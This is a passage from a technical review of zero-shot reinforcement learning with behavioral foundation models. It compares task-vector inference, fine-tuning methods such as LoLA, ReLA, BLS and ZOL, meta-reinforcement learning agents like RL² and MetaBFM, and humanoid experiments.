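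The third test added an error to the predicted successor features. Performance declined as the error grew, but it came close to the random baseline only when the error reached about 1,000. The successor features have a length of at most about 350. This result probably overstates how well the method would cope with a badly trained model, because the artificial error affected only the choice of task vector and left the quality of the policies and features unchanged.

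In all these experiments, a program computes the reward and delivers it immediately with the corresponding state. The user feedback that Bagot and colleagues have in mind could arrive late, and the regression would then match it with the wrong state. A user might also rate whole episodes instead of single steps. Each episode would then give one equation for z instead of 1,000, so an agent with 50 features would need at least 50 rated episodes to determine z by regression, even without noise.

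## Experiments in which the reward is known but fine-tuning still helps

An agent can know its reward exactly and still follow a poor policy. On the clock face, rewards of 1 at both 3 and 9 o'clock cancel out in the task vector, even though the agent has a policy that goes to 3 o'clock and would earn 7.29. Trying a few other task vectors would help, but more information about the reward would not, because the user has already supplied all of it.

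Imperfect pre-training can also cost the agent return, because π_z may then fall short even on φ(s)·z.

### Splitting the return

Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, start from the fact that return is linear in the reward. If z_r is the task vector that the regression gives for r, then the return of any policy π_z splits into two parts:

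return of π_z on r = ψ(z)·z_r + return of π_z on (r − φ·z_r)

The agent can compute ψ(z)·z_r, the return on the projected reward, before it acts. The rest of the return, called the residual, depends on the part of the reward that the regression did not capture.

With a reward of 1 at 3 o'clock only, the policy that walks to 3 has a return of 7.29, made up of a projected part of 1.41 and a residual of 5.88. The policy that walks to 9 has a return of 0, made up of a projected part of −1.41 and a residual of 1.41. The residuals are large, but the projected part alone still ranks the two policies correctly. With rewards at both 3 and 9, the projected part is 0 for every policy and the residual is the whole return.

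In the forward-backward method, the residual comes from multiplying two errors in each state and adding up the products. One is the error in the predicted occupancy and the other is the error in the fitted reward. If either is zero everywhere, so is the residual. (This assumes that F has converged for the given B.)

### ReLA and LoLA

Sikchi and colleagues propose two ways to search for a better task vector, starting from z_r. Neither changes the policy network, so the search covers at most a few hundred numbers instead of the network's millions of weights.

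In ReLA (Residual Latent Adaptation), the agent acts with its current policy plus some noise and stores each transition with its reward. A small neural network, with two layers of 64 units, learns to predict the residual, which is the part of the return that ψ·z_r misses. The agent then moves z in the direction that raises the sum of ψ·z_r and the predicted residual, and repeats the process. Because ReLA keeps ψ at its value for z_r, the network also has to learn how the return changes as z moves and correct any errors in ψ.

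LoLA (Lookahead Latent Adaptation) relies on measured returns. It draws five task vectors around its current estimate and runs each from the same starting state for 100 or 250 steps. It scores each vector by adding the rewards from its run to the pre-trained forecast of later rewards, then shifts the estimate toward the vectors that scored better than the others. With a discount factor of 0.98, the forecast has a weight of at most 0.13, so the score depends mostly on the observed rewards. LoLA needs an environment that it can reset to chosen states, including states from earlier in the search. A simulator allows this, but a physical robot usually doesn't.

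Neither method can find behavior that the agent lacks. Suppose the reward is 1 at 3 o'clock and −5 at 1 o'clock. Starting at 12 o'clock, an agent that takes the longer route to 3 o'clock earns 3.87. But the policies that use the cosine and sine take the shorter route through 1 o'clock, so the best of them earns 2.79. To learn the longer route, the agent would have to change the weights of its policy network.

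### Gains and early losses

Sikchi and colleagues tested both methods on 64 tasks in five simulated domains. Nineteen were control tasks, seven with a point moving through a maze and four each with Cheetah, Quadruped and Walker. The other 45 were for a humanoid with 69 action dimensions. For the control tasks, they used three pre-trained models: a forward-backward model and two that learn their features separately, HILP and PSM. For the humanoid, they used FB-CPR, a pre-trained forward-backward model that also learns to imitate human motion. They ran each experiment for 300 episodes and repeated it with five random seeds.

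Within 20 episodes, LoLA raised the average return by about 10 percent on the control tasks and 40 percent on the humanoid. Overall, searching for a better z brought gains of 10 to 30 percent on the control tasks and 40 to 50 percent on the humanoid. So the agents already had better policies than the ones the regression selected. But the search needed many rewards. Twenty episodes of a control task contain 20,000 steps, while the usual regression needs only 10,000 labelled states. Sikchi and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its performance on the test tasks, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

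Fine-tuning often lowers an agent's performance before improving it. The conventional approach, which updates the whole policy network and learns a new forecast of returns, caused the largest drops. On the humanoid, it destroyed the pre-trained behavior within a few steps, and the agent did not recover quickly. ReLA's performance also dropped at first on the control tasks, mostly in the point maze, but not on the humanoid. Only LoLA improved steadily in every domain. Sikchi and colleagues attribute the drops to forecasts learned from a small amount of new and unfamiliar data. LoLA doesn't learn a forecast, but it also benefits from being able to reset the environment.

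Zheng and colleagues saw no early drop in performance when they fine-tuned whole policy networks on a Quadruped jumping task and a robot-arm task. But they tested the agents only once every 100,000 steps, which is 100 episodes of the jumping task, so their results would not show a drop that began and ended between tests.

### Correcting the task vector without new episodes

If a better policy is already available, the agent may not need to act in order to find it. BLS, the method of Tu and colleagues that adjusts z after the regression, uses only the labelled states that the regression already had. Its motivation is the bound on the lost return mentioned earlier, which has a short proof. Let r̂ be the fitted reward, d̂ the occupancy of the optimal policy for r̂, and d* the occupancy of the optimal policy for the true reward r. The lost return is Σ (d* − d̂) r, divided by (1 − γ). Because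 d̂ is optimal for r̂, Σ (d̂ − d*) r̂ cannot be negative, and adding it gives

lost return ≤ (1/(1 − γ)) × Σ (d̂(s) − d*(s)) × (r̂(s) − r(s))

The bound comes from replacing every reward error with the largest one. The regression reduces only the reward error, and it reduces the average squared error rather than the largest error. The proof also assumes that π_z is optimal for the fitted reward, so the bound doesn't cover losses from imperfect pre-training.

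The agent cannot compute d*, so BLS uses a substitute. It divides the labelled states into a high-reward set G and a low-reward set N, and minimizes

log Σ_G exp(−φ(s)·z) + log Σ_N exp(φ(s)·z) + λ E[(φ(s)·z − φ(s)·z_r)²]

The first term raises the lowest fitted rewards in G, the second lowers the highest in N, and the third keeps the fit close to the regression. The optimization takes about a second. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the reward ranking and the occupancy is observed empirically, not guaranteed.

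Better ranking cannot solve the case with rewards at 3 and 9 o'clock. The two high-reward states have opposite features, so raising the fitted reward at one lowers it at the other. The loss is already at its minimum at z = (0, 0), so BLS changes nothing. LoLA could find one of the two rewards because it compares returns that the agent receives.

On 20 control tasks, BLS raised the average return by 10 percent, from 563 to 619. When Tu and colleagues averaged over four sets of features, BLS improved 18 of the 20 tasks. With forward-backward features alone, it improved ten tasks and made the other ten worse. About four fifths of the net gain with these features came from two point-maze tasks that require following a loop or a square. On the humanoid, BLS improved 42 of 45 tasks.

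*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) corrects z by estimating returns from stored data. Its method, ZOL, weights the labelled states by the occupancy density that the forward-backward method predicts for π_z, so the weighted average of their rewards estimates the policy's return. It then searches for the z with the highest estimate. A softplus function keeps the weights positive, and penalties prevent extreme weights and large changes in z.

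The paper illustrates the problem with a ring-shaped region where most of the stored data lie near the inner edge. The usual formula for z fits the reward well near that edge but blurs it elsewhere. ZOL recovers the shape of the reward with the same features, so the paper attributes the blurring to task inference.

A short calculation suggests that ZOL also works around imperfect pre-training. Without the softplus and the penalties, its estimate is proportional to

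F̄(z) · E[B(s) (r(s) − r̄)]

where r̄ is the average reward and F̄ is F averaged over starting states and actions. This is the model's own forecast of the return on the projected reward. If training were perfect, the usual formula for z, applied to r − r̄, would already give the policy with the highest forecast, and the search would find nothing better. Any improvement must therefore come from the softplus, from the penalties or from flaws in the pre-trained policies. ZOL also worked best with few optimization steps, as one would expect if a longer search starts to exploit errors in the forecast.

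### How much of the fine-tuning gain was an inference error

The table compares the methods on forward-backward models. Asadulaev and colleagues used the 16 control tasks and one set of eight domains from OGBench, a benchmark of mazes, puzzles and robot-arm tasks with sparse rewards. Tu and colleagues used nine OGBench domains and gave ReLA and LoLA 20 episodes per task.

| Method | New episodes? | 16 control tasks (return) | 8 OGBench domains (success) | 9 OGBench domains (success) |
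|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task vector | No | 592.5 | 45% | 40.8% |
| ReLA | Yes | 585.8 | 39% | 38.8% |
| LoLA | Yes | 616.9 | 42% | 41.6% |
| ZOL | No | 627.2 | 47% | 40.2% |
| BLS | No | not tested | not tested | 44.8% |

With sparse rewards, fine-tuning for a few episodes helped little or did harm. Across five sets of features, Tu and colleagues found average success rates of 28.7 percent for the regression, 20.8 percent for ReLA, 27.7 percent for LoLA and 35.1 percent for BLS. An agent that fails to reach the goal sees only low rewards, and it can't learn from these how to change z. But the labelled dataset contains some high-reward states, and BLS can make better use of them.

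ZOL's results are less consistent. Its two-point gain on the eight OGBench domains is small compared with standard deviations of up to 30 points on individual domains. In Tu and colleagues' test, it raised success on one set of robot-arm tasks from 7.6 to 33.5 percent but did worse than the regression in four of the five mazes.

On the control tasks, ZOL gained 6 percent on average and LoLA 4 percent, well below the gains that Sikchi and colleagues reported. Results varied widely between domains. On Quadruped's four tasks, ReLA raised the average return from 441 to 567, while ZOL raised it only to 480, so new episodes helped more there than the offline correction did. On Walker, ReLA lowered the average return from 809 to 671, while ZOL raised it slightly.

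For the humanoid, how BLS compares with LoLA depends on how the agent first computes z. In tests by Tu and colleagues on five FB-CPR models, ordinary regression scored 0.496, where 1 is expert level. A weighted formula, which gives high-reward states more influence, scored 0.613, and applying BLS to the resulting z raised the score to 0.700. That is 41 percent higher than ordinary regression, about the same gain as LoLA achieved after 20 episodes. But FB-CPR usually uses the weighted formula. If LoLA started from it, the comparable gain from BLS is 14 percent, roughly a third of LoLA's.

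To find the causes of the loss, Sikchi and colleagues trained for three million steps to find the best z, using different rewards and data. With the true reward, stored data alone were enough to beat the zero-shot policy, although new episodes generally worked better. Part of the loss was therefore an error in task inference that the agent could have corrected offline. The researchers also searched for the best z for the projected reward. This could not help a perfectly trained agent, because π_z would already be optimal for that reward. HILP and PSM still improved by about 10 to 15 percent on stored data, which suggests that their pre-training was imperfect.

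Offline corrections thus account for all of the gain on the sparse OGBench tasks, where fine-tuning hardly helped, and for a substantial part of the gain elsewhere. A more direct test would start LoLA from a BLS-corrected vector and measure how much LoLA adds.

These corrections are compatible with Ollivier's Proposition 2, which assumes a fixed rule for mapping rewards to task vectors. BLS and ZOL change that rule, so different rewards end up sharing a vector. They can do this because the full reward is still available when the agent computes z.

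### What pre-training actually learns

Zheng and colleagues question whether forward-backward training learns what it is supposed to. They prove that F and B can represent the occupancies of all policies exactly only if z has at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. With fewer dimensions, the error in the predicted return can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. In the clock-face example, if the rewards at 3 and 9 o'clock are each c, the predicted return is still 0 while the best return is 7.29c, so the error grows without limit as c does. The proof doesn't establish how common such rewards are among the tasks users care about.

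They also show that the standard proof of convergence does not apply. F has to predict where the policies lead, but the policies use F to choose their actions, so its training target changes during training. In an environment with only three states, the errors stopped shrinking before they reached zero, even after 100,000 training steps. The learned policies were still close to optimal in this small example.

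Their alternative, one-step FB, learns F and B only for the policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once for each z. In the three-state environment, its errors fell below 10⁻⁶. Across ten larger domains, its zero-shot performance was on average 24 percent better than the original method's. The return rose from 246 to 645 on Quadruped but fell from 400 to 379 on Walker. A single improvement step cannot always reach the optimal policy, so making training more reliable in this way may limit the best performance the method can achieve.

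The choice of features also limits performance. In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) trained features to predict the next state. Without a further constraint, the features of different states became increasingly similar, which narrows the range of rewards they can express. Adding a penalty that keeps the features distinct solved this. On 16 control tasks, with 512 features for every method, the average return was 170 with untrained random features, 586 with the new features, 580 with PSM and 576 with the forward-backward method.

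Methods with similar average scores can differ greatly on single tasks. On the Walker flip task, the forward-backward method scored 977 and the new features scored 493. A user who knows the reward but not which features suit it may therefore still need to fine-tune.

### The best starting point for fine-tuning

Ollivier leaves open which features are best for fine-tuning. The best zero-shot policy can be a poor starting point for it. In the original three-state example, that policy stays in state 3 and never reaches the state with the highest reward.

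*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) analyzes methods that learn a set of policies, called skills, without rewards. Training makes the skills visit states as different as possible from the average over all skills. Formally, it maximizes the mutual information between the skill and the state, which measures how well one can tell from a state which skill the agent is running.

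For an agent that starts with state distribution ρ and then has to adapt to a reward r, they define the cost as

min over d of [regret of d on r + KL(d ‖ ρ)]

where d is the occupancy after adaptation and KL(d ‖ ρ) = Σ d(s) log(d(s)/ρ(s)) measures how far it has moved. An opponent picks the reward that makes this cost as high as possible. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the best starting distribution is then the average state distribution of the learned skills. The agent can produce it by picking a skill at random and running it.

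In the three-state example, the skills are to stay in state 1, 2 or 3, so the best start divides the agent's time equally among the three states. Moving to any single state then results in a loss of log 3, or about 1.1. With a start of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the loss is log 10, or about 2.3, if the opponent puts a very large reward in state 2. If the agent starts with all its time in state 3, as the best zero-shot policy does, the KL term prevents it from ever moving to another state, so its worst-case loss is unlimited.

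In the theorem, adaptation is much easier than it really is, because the agent makes a single, exact move in the space of state distributions. The theorem leaves out how the agent collects data, estimates its state distribution and changes its network's weights to reach the new one. It also concerns the worst possible reward, while the zero-shot loss is an average over a prior. Eysenbach and colleagues also show that the skills generally don't include an optimal policy for every reward, however many the agent learns, so a good starting distribution doesn't make the skills themselves sufficient.

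Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, works with an average over rewards. The agent starts from a reference policy, such as the one that collected the data, and is heavily penalized for departing from it. The resulting policy is nearly the same as after one small step of natural policy gradient, a standard fine-tuning method. It falls short of the best such step by an amount proportional to the squared error in the estimated advantages, where an action's advantage is how much better it is than the reference policy's average choice.

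When a penalty keeps the agent near a reference policy, the best features are the rewards that produce the largest advantages for their size. These features are the same whether the test tasks are white-noise rewards, single goals or a few scattered rewards. Without the penalty, white-noise rewards favored a feature that was almost useless for reaching goals.

Suppose the reference policy on the clock face steps left, steps right or stays put at random, with γ = 0.9. For the cosine and sine, the average squared advantage is 4.2 times the average squared reward. The ratio is 2.8 for waves that go around the clock twice and 0.4 for the fastest wave. The cosine and sine are therefore the best two features that depend only on position.

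Ollivier provides no general algorithm for learning these features, and the result is accurate only for small departures from the reference policy. LoLA and ReLA start from a policy already specialized for the task and adjust it over many episodes, so the best features for them could be different.

In the available experiments, the starting point affects how fast an agent learns. When Sikchi and colleagues started the search from a random z instead of z_r, performance began lower and took much longer to catch up, if it caught up at all. On the two tasks Zheng and colleagues used for fine-tuning, one-step FB was 40 percent more sample-efficient than the original forward-backward method and 2.25 times as sample-efficient as an agent trained from scratch. After a million steps, however, the fine-tuned agents performed about as well as the one trained from scratch.

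## Experiments comparing zero-shot agents with meta-reinforcement learning

In February 2025, Ollivier suggested that meta-reinforcement learning would "probably provide a better solution" than a zero-shot agent if the user cannot fully specify the reward at test time. This was hard to test then because a zero-shot agent, unlike a meta-learner, needed labelled states before it could act. In October 2025, Rupf and colleagues published OpTI-BFM, which lets a zero-shot agent start without labels. In 2026, Grigsby and colleagues directly compared zero-shot agents with meta-reinforcement learning.

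### How a meta-learner learns to explore

Ordinary reinforcement learning produces a policy for one task. Meta-reinforcement learning produces a procedure that turns experience of a new task into a good policy for it. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent spends a trial of several episodes in one task and adapts to it. The outer loop runs many trials on tasks from a training distribution and adjusts the agent so that it adapts better. The quantity to maximize is

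E_task [return of episode K + 1 + … + return of episode H]

where H is the number of episodes in a trial and the first K are free, meaning that their returns do not count.

The number of free episodes affects what the agent should learn. In the three-state example, an agent with γ = 0.1 should stay in state 3. But if its first episode is free, it should try state 1 in that episode and go straight to the better state in the next.

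RL², a widely used method, trains a neural network that has a memory. At every step, the network receives the current state, the last action and the last reward. The memory carries over from one episode to the next and resets only when the task changes. The network's weights stay fixed at test time, so all adaptation happens in the memory.

If RL² trained perfectly on the two rewards of the three-state example, with γ = 0.9 and no free episodes, it would learn the exploring strategy, which earns 9.5 on average. In the example with ten candidate states, it would learn to visit the informative eleventh state first, which Thompson sampling and optimism never do. A meta-learner can therefore learn to gather information deliberately, which OpTI-BFM does not do.

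Beck and colleagues call such behavior Bayes-optimal. It solves the Bayes-adaptive decision process for the training distribution, but the agent needs only sample tasks to learn it, without writing down a prior or computing a belief. Real agents may not be Bayes-optimal. VariBAD, which learns an approximate belief over tasks, outperformed RL² in a grid world and on simulated robots. But according to the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), nobody has shown that VariBAD is Bayes-optimal on more complicated task distributions.

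The outer loop evaluates the agent by its return, so every training task needs a reward function. Suppose the agent that trained on the two three-state rewards is now given the reward (0, 0, 1). It gets 0 in state 1, moves to state 2 and gets 0 again. This sequence never occurred in training, so training did not determine what the agent does next, and it may stay in state 2 forever. A zero-shot agent needs no reward functions from a designer, because it trains on φ(s)·z for many random values of z. If each state has its own feature, OpTI-BFM would try all three states and then stay in state 3.

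Some meta-learners depend less on the training distribution. MAML, for example, learns initial network weights that ordinary policy-gradient training can improve quickly. Beck and colleagues note that under certain conditions MAML can learn any task, including tasks outside the distribution. But it adapts only after complete episodes, whereas RL² can change its behavior at every step.

### New rewards and new environments in ColorGrid

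Grigsby and colleagues began with ColorGrid, a square grid in which every cell has its own reward and the agent has to find the best cell and stay there. The rewards are drawn independently at random, much like the white-noise prior. The agent also sees scrambled cell labels, so crossing a boundary seems to take it to an unrelated cell. Each way of scrambling the labels counts as a separate environment, so a 9 × 9 grid has 81! environments, or about 6 × 10¹²⁰.

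Both agents trained on stored data from a random policy, with varying numbers of environments and reward functions. The meta-learner was a version of RL² adapted to stored data. The zero-shot agent used whichever did better of the forward-backward method and TD-JEPA, which learns its features by predicting future ones. It inferred z from the rewards it observed. In the test, each agent had six episodes of 80 steps in one task.

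The meta-learner did well on its training tasks but needed many training rewards to handle new ones. Grigsby and colleagues attribute this to the narrow prior it learns from a small set of rewards. With only ten training rewards, for example, the value of a single cell almost always reveals which of the ten applies. The agent can learn to check one cell and then walk to the best cell for that reward. This strategy fails on an eleventh reward. Adding environments or rewards helped, but closing the gap between training and test performance required a wide variety of both.

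In a single environment, the zero-shot agent adapted to new rewards without having trained on any, and performed as well as it did with the usual inference from labelled states. It was still improving near the end of the six episodes. With more than one training environment, its performance collapsed.

These results show where each agent can adapt but don't establish which one earns more reward. Grigsby and colleagues set aside the difference in absolute performance in the single environment. They acknowledge that training on stored data is slightly unfair to the meta-learner. In a 5 × 5 grid, the meta-learner performed substantially better when it collected its own data.

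Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, had already explained the collapse. The forward-backward method learns the average future over all its training environments. If half of the clock-face environments have reversed controls, then on average each of the two movement actions leads to either neighboring position with equal probability, so both look equally good and the agent cannot steer. One step would reveal which controls it has, but a policy without memory cannot use that information. Bobrin and colleagues added a network that summarizes the dynamics from a short, reward-free recording and passes the summary to F. In environments with changing dynamics, this gave up to twice the return of earlier methods.

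The collapse in the zero-shot agent's performance therefore comes from uncertainty about the dynamics. Ollivier's suggestion concerns uncertainty about the reward. The relevant test of it is the single environment, where the agent's performance did not collapse.

### MetaBFM

Grigsby and colleagues then combined the two approaches in one agent, MetaBFM. To adapt to new environments, it estimates the current dynamics from everything it has observed in the trial and adds this estimate to the state. The network that produces the estimate learns to predict the next state and which action led from one state to the next.

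A separate experiment tested the estimate of the dynamics on a simulated G1 humanoid that had to follow recorded motions. An agent trained without extra wind or changes in gravity had an average joint-position error of 117.2. Training across a range of winds and gravities raised the error to 132.7. Adding the estimate lowered it to 121.5, which removed about 70 percent of the increase.

MetaBFM's policy chooses actions that maximize

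(1 − α) × ψ·z + α × Q

where ψ·z is the usual forecast of return from the successor features. Q is a second forecast, which the agent learns for the reward

(1 − β) × novelty bonus + β × observed reward

The novelty bonus is high when the agent reaches states it has not yet visited in the current trial, or when its predictions of the dynamics are wrong. During training, α and β vary at random and the policy receives them as inputs, so the user can choose between exploring and exploiting, and between z and observed rewards, without retraining.

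| α | β | What the policy maximizes | Resulting behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ψ·z | Acts as a zero-shot agent, with z inferred from observed rewards |
| 1 | 0 | Novelty bonus | Explores |
| 1 | 1 | Observed reward | Acts as a meta-learner |

The agent can also change α during a trial. In a 5 × 5 ColorGrid with sparse rewards, exploring with a high α in early episodes improved the estimate of z. An agent that did this and then lowered α earned more reward than one that kept α at 0 throughout.

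The exploring policy also supplies training data. On standard control tasks, a behavioral foundation model that collected its own data performed much worse than one trained on stored exploratory data, because its policies soon settled into a narrow range of behavior. A meta-learner usually benefits from collecting its own data, so an agent that combines the two methods has to keep its behavior from narrowing in this way.

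### Rewards inside and outside the training set

In the Wind task, a point starts at the center of a circle and must reach a hidden goal on the edge while a hidden wind pushes it off course. Training used 80 winds and 80 goals, with no goals in the upper-left quarter. The reward at every step is e^(−distance to the goal), plus 1 at the goal.

MetaBFM nearly matched a supervised meta-learner, which trains on given rewards, when goals were in the other three quarters, and MetaBFM using z did much better than the meta-learner when goals were in the upper left. The rewards contained the information the meta-learner needed. For example, if it heads for the upper right when the goal is at the matching point in the upper left, its reward falls from 0.37 to 0.24. But it had never had to respond to such a drop by searching the upper left. MetaBFM took more than 20 episodes to reach its best performance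 on the upper-left goals, although its training trials had lasted only three episodes.

The second test used Walker, a simulated two-legged body. Grigsby and colleagues trained the agents on 10,000 variations of the body and the ground, with different proportions, joint ranges, motor damping and friction. The only training reward was for walking forward, and each trial had two episodes. They then tested the agents on new bodies with six rewards:

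- On walking, MetaBFM did about as well as the supervised meta-learner when it followed observed rewards and noticeably worse when it used z.
- Standing and running gave similar results to walking when MetaBFM followed observed rewards. These tasks require little adaptation, since an agent that walks forward already meets the conditions for standing, an upright body at sufficient height.
- On walking backward, crouching and walking in a crouch, the meta-learner did not adapt to the new reward. MetaBFM using z did, and it kept improving well beyond two episodes.

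The meta-learner's failure is especially clear with the backward-walking reward, because an agent could have received half the maximum just by standing still. This reward is zero for walking forward at 1 meter per second and reaches its maximum for walking backward at the same speed.

MetaWorld, the most complex test, has 50 manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as pressing buttons and opening doors. The agents trained on 45 of them, each with 100 variations of the goal, and had to work out both the task and the goal from experience. When MetaBFM followed observed rewards, it performed about as well as the supervised meta-learner on these 45 tasks and largely repeated its first attempt in later episodes. In exploration mode, it kept moving the gripper to new parts of the table.

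On the five held-out kinds of task, MetaBFM failed whether it followed observed rewards or used z. On the training tasks, its performance depended on how much reward noise its Thompson sampling assumed. With a low assumed noise level, the agent committed early and stopped improving, while higher levels made the second episode worse but allowed progress through 25 episodes. On the held-out tasks, success stayed near zero at every level tested. Better task inference would therefore probably not be enough, and the agent may have lacked the necessary skills, or features that could express the rewards.

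Grigsby and colleagues then tried an easier new reward, for moving the gripper to a hidden target, in all 50 environments. MetaBFM using z kept improving well beyond the two episodes of its training trials, while the other two modes stayed near chance. They chose targets near positions the agent visits when exploring, so this test required a new objective but no new movements. The MetaWorld results also come from a single training run, compared with at least three for the other tasks.

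### What the comparison says about Ollivier's suggestion

A meta-learner works better if the designer can train it on rewards similar to the test rewards. On Walker's training reward, using z gave worse results than the meta-learner, even though MetaBFM had trained on the same bodies. Using z gave better results when the test reward required behavior that the training rewards had not encouraged, provided the agent already had that behavior. Ollivier's suggestion therefore holds only if the training rewards are similar to the test rewards, at least when a zero-shot agent can update z from observed rewards. An agent that computes z only once still needs a description of the reward before it starts, which is the case Ollivier had in mind.

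RL² learns to adapt within the two or three episodes of its training trials, but the advantage of z on new rewards often took many more episodes to develop fully. A user who can run only a few episodes may get little of that advantage.

MetaBFM's results with z do not show how an ordinary zero-shot agent would have done on the same tasks. MetaBFM collected some of its training data while following rewards and some while exploring. On MetaWorld, it also started from demonstrations recorded during a meta-reinforcement learning run that lasted several days. A zero-shot agent with only its own reward-free data would probably have done worse.

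The meta-learners in these experiments were all of the RL² type, so the results may not apply to methods like MAML. The user must also choose a mode for MetaBFM, and a user who does not know the reward may be unable to tell whether it resembles the training rewards. Grigsby and colleagues suggest using validation tasks or a rule that sets α and β during the trial, but they test neither.

A meta-learner can be trained without rewards specified by a designer. In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, Pappalardo (2026) trained one on goals that the system generated itself. A second agent searches for goals that the meta-learner still fails to reach after several episodes of practice. Another network predicts the failure rate for each goal, and training uses goals with a predicted rate between 10 and 90 percent.

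In grid worlds with hidden goals and rules, this meta-learner raised its average return up to threefold over 30 episodes. Over 20 episodes, it reached more than twice as many goals as an agent trained with DIAYN, an earlier method for learning skills without rewards. But in two of the three sets of tasks, it earned no reward on 60 percent of the tasks. Goals based on the number of each kind of object in the grid worked better than goals that required an exact layout, so even without rewards from a designer, someone must still choose which goals the agent should practice. Pappalardo did not test a zero-shot agent, so we don't know whether self-generated goals would close the gap on new rewards.

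No experiment has compared the two approaches with noisy rewards. Grigsby and colleagues computed every reward exactly and delivered it at every step. For MetaWorld, they chose a version with larger step-by-step rewards, partly because they expected these to help infer z. Bagot and colleagues added noise in their grid but did not test a meta-learner. A meta-learner could learn to average out noise if its training rewards were noisy in the same way, while the regression for z does so without such training.

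The number of rewards would also matter if they came from human feedback. Two Walker episodes contain 500 steps, and 20 contain 5,000. If a person had to rate every step, adapting through z could take far more work than adapting with a meta-learner. However, the meta-learner would still need training rewards that resembled what the person wanted.

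## Which tasks meet the assumption

In nearly all the experiments so far, a program computed the reward. In practice, a user has to say what the agent should do. Whether zero-shot reinforcement learning suits the task then depends on whether the user can supply the exact reward before the agent starts, and on whether anything the agent observes later would change its estimate of that reward.

| Task | Is the reward exactly known at the start? | Could later observations change the estimate? |
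|---|---|---|
| Reach a given state | Yes | No |
| Follow a recorded motion | Yes | No |
| Maximize a correct formula | Yes | Only by recovering what the task vector lost |
| Carry out an instruction in words | Only if the words have one meaning | Yes, if the user reacts |
| Please a person who scores or compares behaviors | No | Yes |
| Succeed as judged from camera images | Only if a program can judge stored images | Yes, if a person judges |
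| Respond to prices or needs that change | Only if the changes follow a known schedule | Yes |
| Maximize a formula that contains a mistake | The formula is known, the intended reward is not | Only if the user corrects it |

### Reaching a goal

The assumption holds most clearly for goal-reaching, which Ollivier gives as an example. If the reward is positive at a goal g and 0 everywhere else, z is proportional to Cov(φ)⁻¹ φ(g), and z identifies the goal if every state has different features. If every task is to reach a goal, the posterior mean is therefore the reward for reaching g, and the agent learns nothing about its task when it arrives and receives the reward it expected.

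Ollivier adds that an agent that only has to reach goals hardly needs zero-shot methods, because it could use the goal g as the task vector and train on reaching goals directly. Goal-reaching matters here because users also want the agent to do other tasks.

The argument requires the exact z, but many agents keep only its direction. Bagot and colleagues describe scaling every task vector to the same length as standard practice. This can give different goals the same vector, even though multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change its optimal policy. In the earlier example of five positions on a line, where position is the only feature, goals at positions 1 and 2 give z = 0.1 and z = 0.2. After scaling, both give z = 1. If the two goals are equally likely, the best fixed policy from position 0 earns 4.5 on average, while an agent that knew the goal would earn 8.55. The cosine and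 sine on the clock face avoid this problem because each position has its own direction.

Knowing the goal also doesn't guarantee that the agent can reach it. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) tested FB-CPR, the humanoid model from the fine-tuning experiments, on 50 hand-picked target poses. The agent reached the pose in 48 percent of attempts, and a larger version reached it in 66 percent. Agents trained separately for each pose with TD3, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, reached it in 98 percent. Because the target poses were fully known, the shortfall came from the pre-trained agent.

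People also mean different things by "goal". Tirinzoni and colleagues measured whether the agent ever reached the pose and how close it stayed to it on average. A planning method that used the simulator had a higher success rate than FB-CPR, 73 percent against 48, but a lower average closeness, 0.47 against 0.68, because it reached poses without holding them. Ollivier's reward is counted at every step, so it favors staying at the goal, but a user may want the agent to arrive once and then stop. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) models a similar misunderstanding. In it, a person considers only demonstrations that end at the goal, because "goal" can mean "end", while the robot treats the goal as one feature among several.

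A goal state can specify more than the user cares about. A robot's goal state includes every joint angle and velocity, even if the user only wants a cup on the table. A photograph specifies too little, and a description in words specifies even less. A single image of a moving robot doesn't determine its speed, and the agent can't tell from the image whether the user cares about the cup, the table or the lighting.

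A goal state also doesn't specify what should happen on the way. Every other state has a reward of 0, so the agent has no reason to avoid knocking over a vase unless doing so delays it. Tirinzoni and colleagues noticed that the TD3 agents tended to reach their poses faster but move less naturally. When 50 people compared video clips, they rated FB-CPR's movement more human-like for 69 percent of the goals and TD3's for 6 percent, although TD3 reached the goal more often.

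### Formulas and recorded motions on humanoids

Tirinzoni and colleagues also wrote 45 reward formulas for movements at various speeds and heights, and tested how well the agent could follow about 3 hours of recorded human motion. In simulation, the agent earned 61 percent of TD3's return on the formulas and followed 83 percent of the test recordings. A 300-step episode took about 12 seconds: seven to compute the reward at stored states, three to compute z and two to run the policy.

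Li and colleagues applied the approach to a physical Unitree G1. They defined 24 rewards, each between 0 and 1 per step. One requires the robot to stand still with its pelvis above 60 centimeters, and others specify a walking direction and speed or the height of the wrists. In simulation, the model they deployed earned an average of 222 out of a possible 500. They tested some of these rewards on the robot and judged the results by watching. The robot sat, crouched, walked at commanded speeds and raised its arms. It also performed tasks defined by sums of rewards, such as walking backward with raised arms.

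The user in these tests was a researcher who could write the reward as a formula over exact heights and velocities, and nobody had to measure it on the robot.

Even with an exact reward formula, the task vector depended on chance, because Li and colleagues computed it from a random sample of states. Different samples led to different behaviors for the same reward. Li and colleagues present this as useful variety for one arm-raising reward, but for standing still, a few samples gave very poor results. States from recorded human motion gave better policies for walking, while states from the agent's own training gave better ones for turning and crouching. An agent that observed its rewards could notice that it had a bad task vector, but it would learn nothing new about the formula.

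The robot also did not maximize the user's formula alone. During pre-training, its policies maximized

F·z + λ_D Q_D + λ_R Q_R

where F·z is the usual forecast for the task, Q_D favors human-like movement and Q_R contains six penalties. These cover joints near their limits, abrupt changes of action, contact between body parts, badly oriented feet, ankle roll and slipping. Leaving the penalties out made little difference in simulation and sometimes seemed to improve the scores, but it made the physical robot highly unstable.

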